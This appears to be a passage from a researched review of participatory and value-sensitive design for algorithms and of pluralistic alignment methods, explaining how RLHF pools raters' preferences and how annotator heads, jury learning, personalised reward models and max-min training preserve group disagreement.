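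### Models that vote on food deliveries

On Wikipedia, researchers or developers still turned what people said into code. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried to give the community more of that job. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteer drivers take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Employees decided who got each donation, and they tended to remember organisations they had used recently. This was part of the reason 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations, and a model trained to imitate the employees would have learned the same pattern.

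Staff, donors, drivers and recipient organisations each built a model of their own views. A participant saw two possible recipients at a time, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and chose one. After 40 to 50 such choices, the computer estimated the participant's weights. If x is the list of facts about a recipient and βᵢ is the list of participant i's weights, the recipient's score is

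uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

that is, each fact multiplied by its weight, and the results added up. The method allows for some inconsistency, so it expects people to choose the higher-scoring recipient usually but not always.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the study, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule. One man kept his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his choices, against 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when writing rules, and to travel time when choosing between cases. She picked the model that matched her daily work, though it is hard to say which of the two represented her values.

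The models then vote by the Borda rule. With m possible recipients, each model gives m − k points to the recipient it ranks in place k, and the recipient with the most points comes first. Participants thought the groups should have unequal influence and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, drivers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose, to take invented rankings, that all the staff models rank three pantries A, B, C, while everyone else's models rank them B, C, A:

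- A gets 46 × 2 + 54 × 0 = 92 points.
- B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154 points.
- C gets 46 × 0 + 54 × 1 = 54 points.

B wins, since it is nobody's last choice. An employee still makes the final decision, choosing from a list of the top twelve that shows how each group ranked them.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It would have lowered the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all, from 68 under the employees' allocations to 42. Donations would also have gone to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median journey would have shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

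The simulation couldn't show whether drivers would accept the new journeys or whether pantries could handle the food. The people who eat the food didn't take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought recipients knew too little about the delivery process. Pantry staff spoke for them instead. Participation raised most people's trust in the charity, but one driver trusted it less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, which may have been a reasonable response.

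### Stated values that failed families

San Francisco's school district had written down its values, but its school assignment system failed to meet them. In 2011, the district began assigning children with a matching algorithm, which follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. The district wanted a transparent and simple process, equity and diversity, good schools, and a sense of community. Parents ranked as many schools as they liked. Siblings of current pupils had priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. Economists had proved that families couldn't gain by misstating their preferences. By December 2018, the school board had found that segregation had increased, and it voted to replace the system.

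Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used value-sensitive design to find out what had gone wrong. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. By the measure the algorithm maximises, disadvantaged families did very well, since 96% of children with area priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the children with area priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third-graders met the state's English standard, which was higher than the average in their own neighbourhoods (31.6%) but well below the average in the schools where the other children enrolled (57.2%).

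A family's "first choice" can reflect its constraints as well as its preferences. One mother without a car rejected a school because she couldn't get a kindergartner with special needs up the hill to it in the rain. The algorithm treated her ranking as a preference, with no record of the reason for it. Researching 72 school programmes also took time that some families didn't have. Children with area priority listed 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other children, though some families with priority may have listed fewer because they were confident of a place. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and several thought it was a lottery.

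Robertson and colleagues think that talking to families early might have exposed these assumptions. That is plausible, but it depends largely on which families the district talked to. Of the 12 parents who described their households to the researchers, one reported a low income, and every household had at least one parent with a university degree. A district that recruited in the same way would have heard mainly from people who could cope with the system. Asking families about the algorithm also leaves out the option of not relying on one. Some people would rather the district improve the schools in poorer neighbourhoods than help children leave them, and no method of matching pupils to schools can make those improvements.

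### What users of an AI agent care about

More recently, researchers have used VSD to study people who delegate work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with few pauses for approval. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The researchers collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 and kept 73,093 first-person accounts. The language model GPT-5 mini labelled each account with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met and any outcome the user mentioned. Of the 21 values on the list, 12 came from Friedman's work, and the researchers added nine for agents, such as affordability and meaningful human control.

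Particular values tended to be associated more with the conditions users set for the agent, such as what it could spend, which files it could reach and when it had to ask permission, than with the underlying language model. Of the posts about whether the agent did its task effectively, 67.7% described a value as met, compared with 34.7% of posts about the burden on the user's resources and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. Agent benchmarks usually score task completion, the area where users were most satisfied.

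The 10.7% does not mean that agents usually expose people to harm, because somebody who posts about a risk has probably just had a fright, and the model labelled both the value and the outcome from the same passage. Human coders agreed with at least 90% of the model's labels in a sample of 400 posts, but they could see those labels while deciding, and the team had used the same posts to refine its definitions. The people whose messages an agent reads or answers are indirect stakeholders, and their concerns would appear in the posts only if a user happened to mention them.

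Ma and colleagues in effect carried out the first of the five steps on a very large scale. They suggest design changes where users' values most often went unmet, but they did not build a different agent with those users and test it.

### Cost and small samples

Zhu and colleagues concede that this process takes a company longer than training a model on existing data. Their recruitment project lasted nine months and ended with 16 active organisers. In the WeBuildAI project, participants attended four or five sessions over a year for $10 an hour. Five hours from each of 15 people comes to $750 at that rate, so the main expense was surely the researchers' time.

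Lee and colleagues reply that not every algorithm needs this treatment. If everyone agrees on the measure, for instance because the charity only wants to minimise driving time, a closed design process is cheaper and adequate. Participation is worth the expense when an organisation doesn't know how to balance its aims, or when it depends on the goodwill of the people its decisions affect. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend their method for problems without a clear right answer, and they aim for improvement rather than a perfectly just system. Neither team estimated the cost of leaving stakeholders out. The San Francisco district had to start again after seven years, which suggests that the cost can be large, though nobody knows whether consultation would have prevented the restart.

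Lee and colleagues say they deliberately chose a small group to get detailed feedback, and planned to recruit more widely afterwards, including the pantries' clients. Smith and colleagues stopped interviewing each group when they heard nothing new, then posted a draft on a public Wikipedia forum, where editors confirmed the five values. The researchers recommend short surveys of many more editors as a next step.

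These are fair answers to the complaint that 15 or 16 people are too few to discover what matters to a community, but they are a weaker defence of an algorithm's numerical weights. Three employees held 46% of the votes at 412 Food Rescue, so replacing one of them could have changed where the food went. Larger samples would make such weights more stable, but they wouldn't fix the more common fault in these studies, which is that the people with most to lose were the hardest to reach. For the Wikipedia tool, talking to five confused beginners would probably have been more useful than surveying another fifty organisers.

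## Learning one objective from pooled human judgements

At 412 Food Rescue, each participant had a separate model, and the differences between the models stayed visible until the vote. Companies that train chatbots usually merge people's judgements earlier, by fitting one model to many raters' choices without including data on who made which choice. A norm that only some raters hold can then be lost before anyone has discussed it. There are still good reasons to pool judgements.

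### The case for a single objective

A company that releases a chatbot has to give it some default behaviour, because it must answer new users, usually without any information about them. A pooled objective at least bases that default on many people's judgements rather than the tastes of a few engineers.

People also share many norms. For instance, most think it acceptable to take a penny lying in the street, but not cash from a wallet lying there. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, relied on such agreement to build ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They hoped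 that models with this kind of knowledge could eventually steer chatbots away from bad outputs. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the developers of Delphi, a model that judges everyday actions, later merged ETHICS with three other collections into one dataset.

Pooling also reduces noise. Raters get tired, misread a reply or click the wrong button. If 80% of people would accept a phrase, an estimate from 100 raters has a standard error (a typical sampling error) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. If a developer splits those raters into ten groups of ten, each group's standard error rises to about 13 points, and many apparent differences between groups will be due to chance.

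Group labels can also stereotype people. A chatbot that gave religious answers to everyone in a religious region would treat the atheists who live there as believers. A single objective is also easier to audit, because testers can run one set of tests and compare the results with last month's, while fifty community models need fifty sets.

### How raters' choices become a reward

In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit the reward model, r, to many such choices and then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

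Because raters supply choices and not scores, developers need an assumption that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. When a rater picks a, the loss is −ln σ(r(a) − r(b)), which is small if the model already scored a well above b. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same loss to train a model that ranks situations by how pleasant they are.

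The formula allows for people who choose inconsistently, but it gives everyone the same underlying scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This can include the rater's identity, income and instructions. Sometimes nobody can recover it afterwards. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists an Anthropic dataset of 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators that doesn't show who made each comparison.

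The raters' instructions matter because the values in the data aren't always the raters' own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide a model, but project managers and clients often decide which values to prioritise. For the pleasantness rankings in ETHICS, workers had to take the perspective of a typical person from the United States.

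### A phrase that two communities judge differently

Suppose raters choose between two replies that differ only in one phrase. Community A supplies 60% of the raters, and 90% of them accept the phrase, meaning that they pick the reply containing it. Community B supplies the other 40%, and 10% of them accept it. The pooled rate of acceptance is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Let d be the reward of the reply with the phrase minus the reward of the reply without it. The average loss is then

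−0.58 × ln σ(d) − 0.42 × ln(1 − σ(d)),

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.58. Solving for d gives ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. If the developers had fitted a model to A alone, they would have got ln(0.9 / 0.1), about 2.2, and for B alone about −2.2.

So the reward model learns a mild preference for the phrase that neither community holds. A single community in which most people were nearly indifferent could also have produced the 0.32, and the score does not distinguish the two cases. Changing the proportions of raters could reverse the result. If A supplied 45% of the raters, the pooled rate would be 46% and d would be about −0.16.

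The next stage can make the preference much stronger. Developers usually penalise the chatbot, with a weight β, for moving away from its original behaviour. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, the best policy under this objective uses the phrase with probability σ(0.32 / β). This is 58% for β = 1 but 96% for β = 0.1. With a light penalty, a 58–42 split among raters therefore produces a chatbot that uses the phrase almost every time, and its default behaviour no longer reflects B's norm.

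### The Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the rater's context is hidden, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer a reply to the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any reply any score. The food charity also used Borda counts to combine its models' rankings, but its participants had discussed how much weight each group should have. In a reward model, a group's weight depends on how many comparisons it happened to supply.

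Suppose, for example, that a chatbot can offer a grieving user a secular, religious or mixed reply. Sixty per cent of raters rank the secular reply first, the mixed one second and the religious one last. The other 40 per cent rank the mixed reply first, the religious one second and the secular one last.

- The secular reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%.
- The mixed reply beats the secular one 40% of the time and the religious one 100% of the time, for an average of 70%.
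- The religious reply beats the secular one 40% of the time and never beats the mixed one, for an average of 20%.

The mixed reply wins although most raters prefer the secular one. If the developers had left out the religious reply, the secular one would have won by 60 to 40, so the outcome depends on which replies raters see. The majority could also have made the secular reply win by pretending to like the mixed reply least. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooled training gives annotators this incentive to misreport.

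Pooling also ignores how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from well-off families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. In an invented example, each of these users, 80% of the total, loses 1 point in wasted time if the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of choices go against it, and the fitted reward difference is ln(0.2 / 0.8), about −1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such choices can always rank replies by average benefit.

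They also proved that the pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Tiredness and carelessness may well work this way. Income in the Pell Grant example does not, because it changes the value of one particular reply. Giving strong feelings more weight would not always be wise either, since it could give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

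In the same paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on real comparisons, half of which Anthropic's raters had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time and the harmlessness model 3.7%, with the combined model in between at 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful reply only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while the combined model picked it 68.2% of the time. The experiment pooled two criteria rather than two communities, but it isolates the effect of pooling better than a study of finished chatbots can.

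### What feedback did to opinions in 2023

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), is still useful because it compared models trained with and without human feedback. It put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine language models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It then scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched that of each of 60 demographic groups, from 0 (as far apart as the answer scale allows) to 1 (identical).

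| Group | OpenAI's davinci, without feedback | OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The match got worse for every group in the table, and most of all for conservative and poorer people. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income groups. These groups resemble the raters OpenAI had reported for an earlier system, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters behind the production models are unknown.

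The answers also became less varied. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. It reproduced the most common answer among liberals and moderates but not the disagreement within those groups.

Pooling could explain both changes, since the raters' backgrounds determine which answer wins and a light penalty then lets the model give that answer almost every time. But a model trained on one person's choices could become just as certain, so narrow answers alone don't show that pooling was the cause. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models without feedback, so feedback doesn't always have this effect. The companies also described their models incompletely, and the two in the table may differ in other ways.

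The feedback raters can't be responsible for all of the mismatch. All nine models, including those trained without human feedback, were further from the American population as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. The models without feedback had learned from internet text, which Santurkar and colleagues suggest is why their opinions were so alike.

### Choices that raters never get

A norm can also disappear because raters never see a reply that expresses it. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, people chose among four replies: one that leaned towards a value, one that leaned towards its opposite, a balanced one, and a Llama model's default reply. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to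 secular and rational ones, and the second from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression.

People in every country varied widely on both scales. When answering in English, the 21 language models scored almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. Some of the human variation is probably noise, because each person answered only about 14 requests relevant to these scales. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies, which may reflect differences in their training text.

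Developers usually produce candidate replies by sampling from a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies this way, the set contained at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. A rater who wants religious comfort can't express that preference when all four replies are secular.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this prevents learning. A language model acted as the judge and always picked the reply that better fitted one chosen value, such as tradition, so there was no disagreement to average away. Models fine-tuned on the usual candidates still hardly shifted towards the value. Drawing the candidates from 21 models didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets containing a traditional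 reply rose to 60%, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training replies and scored the results, so the win rates measure whether the models learned the judge's preference, not whether people would like their replies.

Narrow sampling can therefore remove a norm even when judgements are not pooled, and recording who the raters are would not restore it. More varied candidates would not help community B, because its raters already saw both replies and their preference still lost.

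### Similar replies from different models

If rival companies' models all give the same answers, one company's raters can hardly be the full explanation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They suggest shared data or training on machine-written text as possible causes, but say the exact causes remain unclear.

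Researchers disagree about how unusual these figures are. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with scores for replies to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared replies that answer the same request with different ideas, and found that 20–32% of those pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

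When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. There is still no human baseline, and many people might make the same comparison. Time also produced some of the least varied replies among the study's twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each reply in a sample, and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well where individuals disagreed, even when the replies were of similar overall quality. One would expect this from a model based on a single standard of quality. But the average of widely varying ratings is also less certain, which might explain part of the drop.

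### When one default is good enough

The objection about stereotypes can be checked against the phrase example. If the chatbot uses the phrase with everyone, it misjudges 42% of people. If it uses the phrase with members of A and avoids it with members of B, it misjudges 10% of each community. Separate treatment does stereotype that 10%, but pooling misjudges about four times as many people. If 70% of A and 60% of B accepted the phrase instead, both communities would get the same default either way, so using the labels would reduce privacy without any benefit.

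Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the 58–42 case by leaving disputed scenarios out of their ETHICS dataset. This filter removes a scenario that a community objects to only if the community is large enough to bring agreement below the threshold. If a community makes up 3% of the raters and all of them object, agreement can still be 97%, and the scenario passes even the 95% test. The filter also misses objections from people the researchers didn't recruit. The dataset came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of its everyday moral judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign of some cultural disagreement and called for future work to include more stakeholders and more varied values.

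A chatbot has to respond to disputed questions that a dataset could omit. The company could let users request something other than the default response. The prompting experiments suggest that this often works, because the models can still produce the less common replies. It helps less when users don't know what they are missing. The low-income student in the Pell Grant example would have to ask about a grant they may never have heard of.

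A single number is easy to track in an audit but can hide who is dissatisfied. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers combined many different human judgements into one "win rate" over GPT-3. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without asking for whom. A company can keep one objective and still ask this if it records something about its raters. With a few hundred raters from A and B, the gap between 90% and 10% would be obvious. Without that record, an auditor would see only the combined 58% and might reasonably conclude that most people mildly like the phrase.

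## Keeping disagreement between groups inside the model

A developer who keeps a record of the raters can also use that record during training to build a pluralistic model, which represents several groups' values rather than one combined set.

### What a majority vote throws away

One reason to build pluralistic models is that some disagreements between annotators follow group lines. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech, and a study in which annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Crowd-work platforms have few such people, so a majority vote would usually go against the annotators who probably understood the tweets best.

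Voting also produces inconsistent labels, because only a few people label each post and different posts get different people. Suppose 40% of a large pool of annotators always consider a certain phrase hateful and the other 60% never do. If three randomly chosen annotators label each post, the chance that at least two of them object to the phrase is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

About 35% of the posts containing the phrase are therefore labeled "hateful" and 65% "acceptable", although every annotator was perfectly consistent. A model that learns from the majority labels can only treat the difference as noise, but one that also receives the annotators' identities could predict every individual label.

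Under majority voting, whose judgement counts depends on who signed up to label the data. Pluralists want designers to make that choice openly, which doesn't require treating all views as equally good. A designer could, for instance, give the people a comment insults more influence than bystanders over whether it stays up.

But disagreement doesn't always come from values, so a designer who preserves all of it will also preserve many mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of disagreement: badly designed annotation tasks, ambiguous texts, and differences in the annotators' perspectives. It gives an agreement score of only 27%, after correction for chance, for GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts labeled with the emotions they express. Moral differences are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement there, since the annotators were deciding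 such things as whether a post expressed surprise.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In a 2024 roadmap for pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home. Under Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of ideas that a society considers acceptable, a single reply presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, the reply follows a specified view, such as a Confucian view of duties to parents. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of that population would answer that the move is acceptable, about 70% of the model's replies give that answer.

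A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. A distributional model would be useful for piloting an opinion survey, but someone who asks it for advice once gets a single view picked at random. An Overton reply would serve that person better, if someone has decided which answers are reasonable.

### A separate output for each annotator

Davani and colleagues keep annotators apart inside the model itself. The text of a post, x, goes into BERT, a language model that converts it into a list of 768 numbers, h(x). Each annotator j has a small output layer, or "head", with its own weights Wⱼ. The head turns the list into a prediction of that annotator's label:

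pⱼ(x) = softmax(Wⱼ h(x)),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The objective adds up the losses for all the labels that exist and skips annotators who never saw the post. An error in predicting annotator 5's label changes W₅ and the shared part of the model but leaves the other heads alone. The shared part can therefore learn from everyone's labels what hostile language is like, while each head learns where one person draws the line. The predictions come together only at the end, by majority vote or by another rule that the designer prefers.

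Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, and on GoEmotions, which had 82 annotators. Across seven yes-or-no tasks (hate speech and six emotions), the model with separate heads matched or outperformed a model trained on majority labels. The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty. A forum could use this spread to identify disputed posts and send them to a human moderator.

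The accuracy test compared the heads' combined vote with the annotators' majority label. It shows that keeping disagreement needn't reduce accuracy by this usual standard, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the labels of annotators in the minority.

A head also needs enough labels to learn from. Belay and colleagues point out that some GoEmotions annotators labelled only 3 posts while others labelled 4,800, and that one hate-speech dataset has more than 8,000 annotators. They propose first grouping annotators by how often each pair agrees on texts both have labelled, again correcting for chance. A clustering algorithm puts annotators who tend to agree into the same group, and each group's label for a text is the majority label among its members. The model then needs only one output per group. On a dataset in Nigerian Pidgin, this reduced eleven annotators to three groups.

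In tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages, the grouped models classified texts better than both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators. However, the method sets the number of groups to the smallest number of people who labelled any one text, regardless of how many views exist. With three annotators per text, five distinct views would have to fit into three groups.

These tests also used majority labels as the correct answers, and such labels can contain value judgements. In the hate-speech data for Amharic, Somali and three other African languages, four annotators sometimes split two against two, and these ties were labelled "hate".

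### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the designer chooses whose judgement should count by specifying an imaginary jury. The model learns to predict each annotator's labels, partly from personal information such as gender, race, education, age, political affiliation and religiosity. The designer might ask for a jury of twelve that includes six speakers of a minority dialect. The system then picks annotators who fit this description, predicts how each would label a new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict.

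Suppose each dialect speaker has a 20% chance of marking a comment as abusive, and every other annotator has a 70% chance. A 12-person jury with one dialect speaker casts an average of 0.2 + 11 × 0.7 = 7.9 votes for "abusive", so the comment is usually removed. With six dialect speakers, the average falls to 6 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 = 5.4, and the comment usually stays up. If dialect speakers made up 2% of the annotators, a randomly chosen jury would seldom include more than one. The designer's choice of how many to include therefore reverses the usual verdict, and anyone who dislikes the result can see which number to challenge.

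Jury learning requires personal data about the annotators. Belay and colleagues' grouping method needs only anonymous identification numbers, but the groups it finds have no names, so a designer would struggle to explain why "group 2" deserves half the seats. A jury can also make a small sample look representative. If only four of the annotators spoke the dialect, the six seats for dialect speakers would represent the opinions of those four people, who may not be typical of the group.

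### Reward models that distinguish between raters

Pooled reward models for chatbots receive no information about the rater. Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, have the system estimate what is missing. One network reads a few of a rater's choices and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model receives z along with the reply, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

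P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)).

Training adjusts both networks together, so z comes to contain whatever helps predict the rater's choices. Raters from the two communities that disagreed about a phrase would tend to get different values of z, so the phrase could raise the reward for one community and lower it for the other. Nobody would have to ask raters which community they belonged to. The system can estimate z for a new user from a few choices, without retraining.

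*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) protects the group that a chatbot serves worst. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats the two steps. It then trains a single chatbot to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups.

Suppose a group making up 80% of users gives one style of reply a reward of 10 and another a reward of 7, while the other 20% give them 2 and 6. The first style has the higher average, 8.4 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) against 6.8 (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6). The max-min rule selects the second style because its lowest reward from either group is 6, compared with 2 for the first.

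The max-min rule requires comparing rewards across groups, and raters' choices don't determine how to do that. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 6 to all of the small group's rewards, making them 8 and 12, would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The max-min rule, however, would then pick the first style. Developers have to decide what counts as the same level of satisfaction in each group before they can say which group is worst off. The rule also protects every group equally, whatever its size, including a group of careless raters.

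Max-min training changes whose values prevail when values conflict, but it still gives all users the same chatbot, with one norm for everyone. A reward model that includes z can support different behaviour for different users.

### Community models and value profiles

In Modular Pluralism (Feng and colleagues, 2024), a large general model uses the outputs of several smaller ones, each trained on texts from one community. To present a range of views, each community model generates a comment on the question, and the main model combines the comments into one reply. To follow a particular view, the main model draws on the community model that best fits that view. To match a population, the system averages the community models' answer probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population. A developer who has overlooked a community can add a model for it without retraining the main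 one.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) describe a group's values in the prompt instead of using community models. They first needed a way to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. When they had several language models score texts from −10 to 10, the models' scores had different signs for 48% of the texts. Having the models rank texts instead reduced this to 29%. Rankings also matched human annotations of which of two texts expressed a value more strongly 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% for scores.

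Kim and colleagues therefore built a database of ranked texts. For each value, they took 10,000 texts and had language models compare them, mostly in pairs. They turned the comparisons into scores with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. To score a new reply, a judge model ranks it three times among five texts with known scores. A separate network, trained on texts about values, duties and rights, estimates which values a reply is about.

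They used these tools to build value profiles for 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA, the poll questions from Santurkar and colleagues' study. Using 5% of the data, they scored each group's answers on each value, giving more weight to values closely related to the answer. They then put the profile in a prompt and asked a model to predict the group's most common answer. They compared this method with a prompt that only named the group and with Modular Pluralism.

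| Model | Plain prompt | Modular Pluralism | Value profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32B) | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 (32B) | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

The profiles improved average accuracy for all three models but reduced accuracy on some attributes. With Phi-4, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups and fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regional ones. With GLM-4, the profiles did worse than the plain prompt on region, education, ideology and party, four of the eight attributes. Perhaps the models already had enough information about these groups that adding a list of values interfered more than it helped.

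Modular Pluralism did worse than the plain prompt every time at predicting a group's top answer. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and it didn't measure whether community models help a chatbot present a range of views.

### Learning the value systems of a society

A person could not learn what a group cares about by reading z or a community model's weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, wanted a model that people could read. They studied 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes, and the interval between trains.

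The model gives each route e a score for each of three values, and a group's overall score for the route is a weighted sum:

score(e) = w_time × A_time(e) + w_cost × A_cost(e) + w_comfort × A_comfort(e).

Everyone shares the functions A, which describe how well a route serves each value, but the weights w, which add up to 1, differ between groups. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and improving each group's fit. It also pushes the groups' preferences apart to avoid ending up with several groups that want the same thing. It prioritizes getting the meaning of the values right over predicting people's choices.

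With three groups, the results averaged over ten runs were as follows:

| Largest weight | Travellers | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time (0.70) | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost (0.89) | 38 | 81.6% |

The algorithm grouped travellers without data on why they were travelling, yet the groups fit their reasons. In the group that cared most about time, 23% were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost-conscious group, compared with 8% of all travellers. Some of these differences may reflect the trip rather than the person, since the same person may pay for speed on a business trip and want a cheap ticket for a day's shopping.

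It isn't clear that predicting the travellers' choices required separate value systems. A single set of weights predicted 80.7% of choices, and three sets raised this only to 84.5%. One neural network for all travellers, with no explicit values, predicted 96.4%. These figures apparently measure accuracy on the training data, so the network may have memorised some choices. Even so, its higher accuracy suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between groups came from the simple formula used in the other models.

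The three value systems offer an explanation that a traveller could dispute, but its definition of comfort is a weak point. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined one route as more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where each route was better in one respect, the model could rank either one as more comfortable. With a single group, the model put nearly all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it exploited this freedom. The same freedom may also have enlarged the comfort group.

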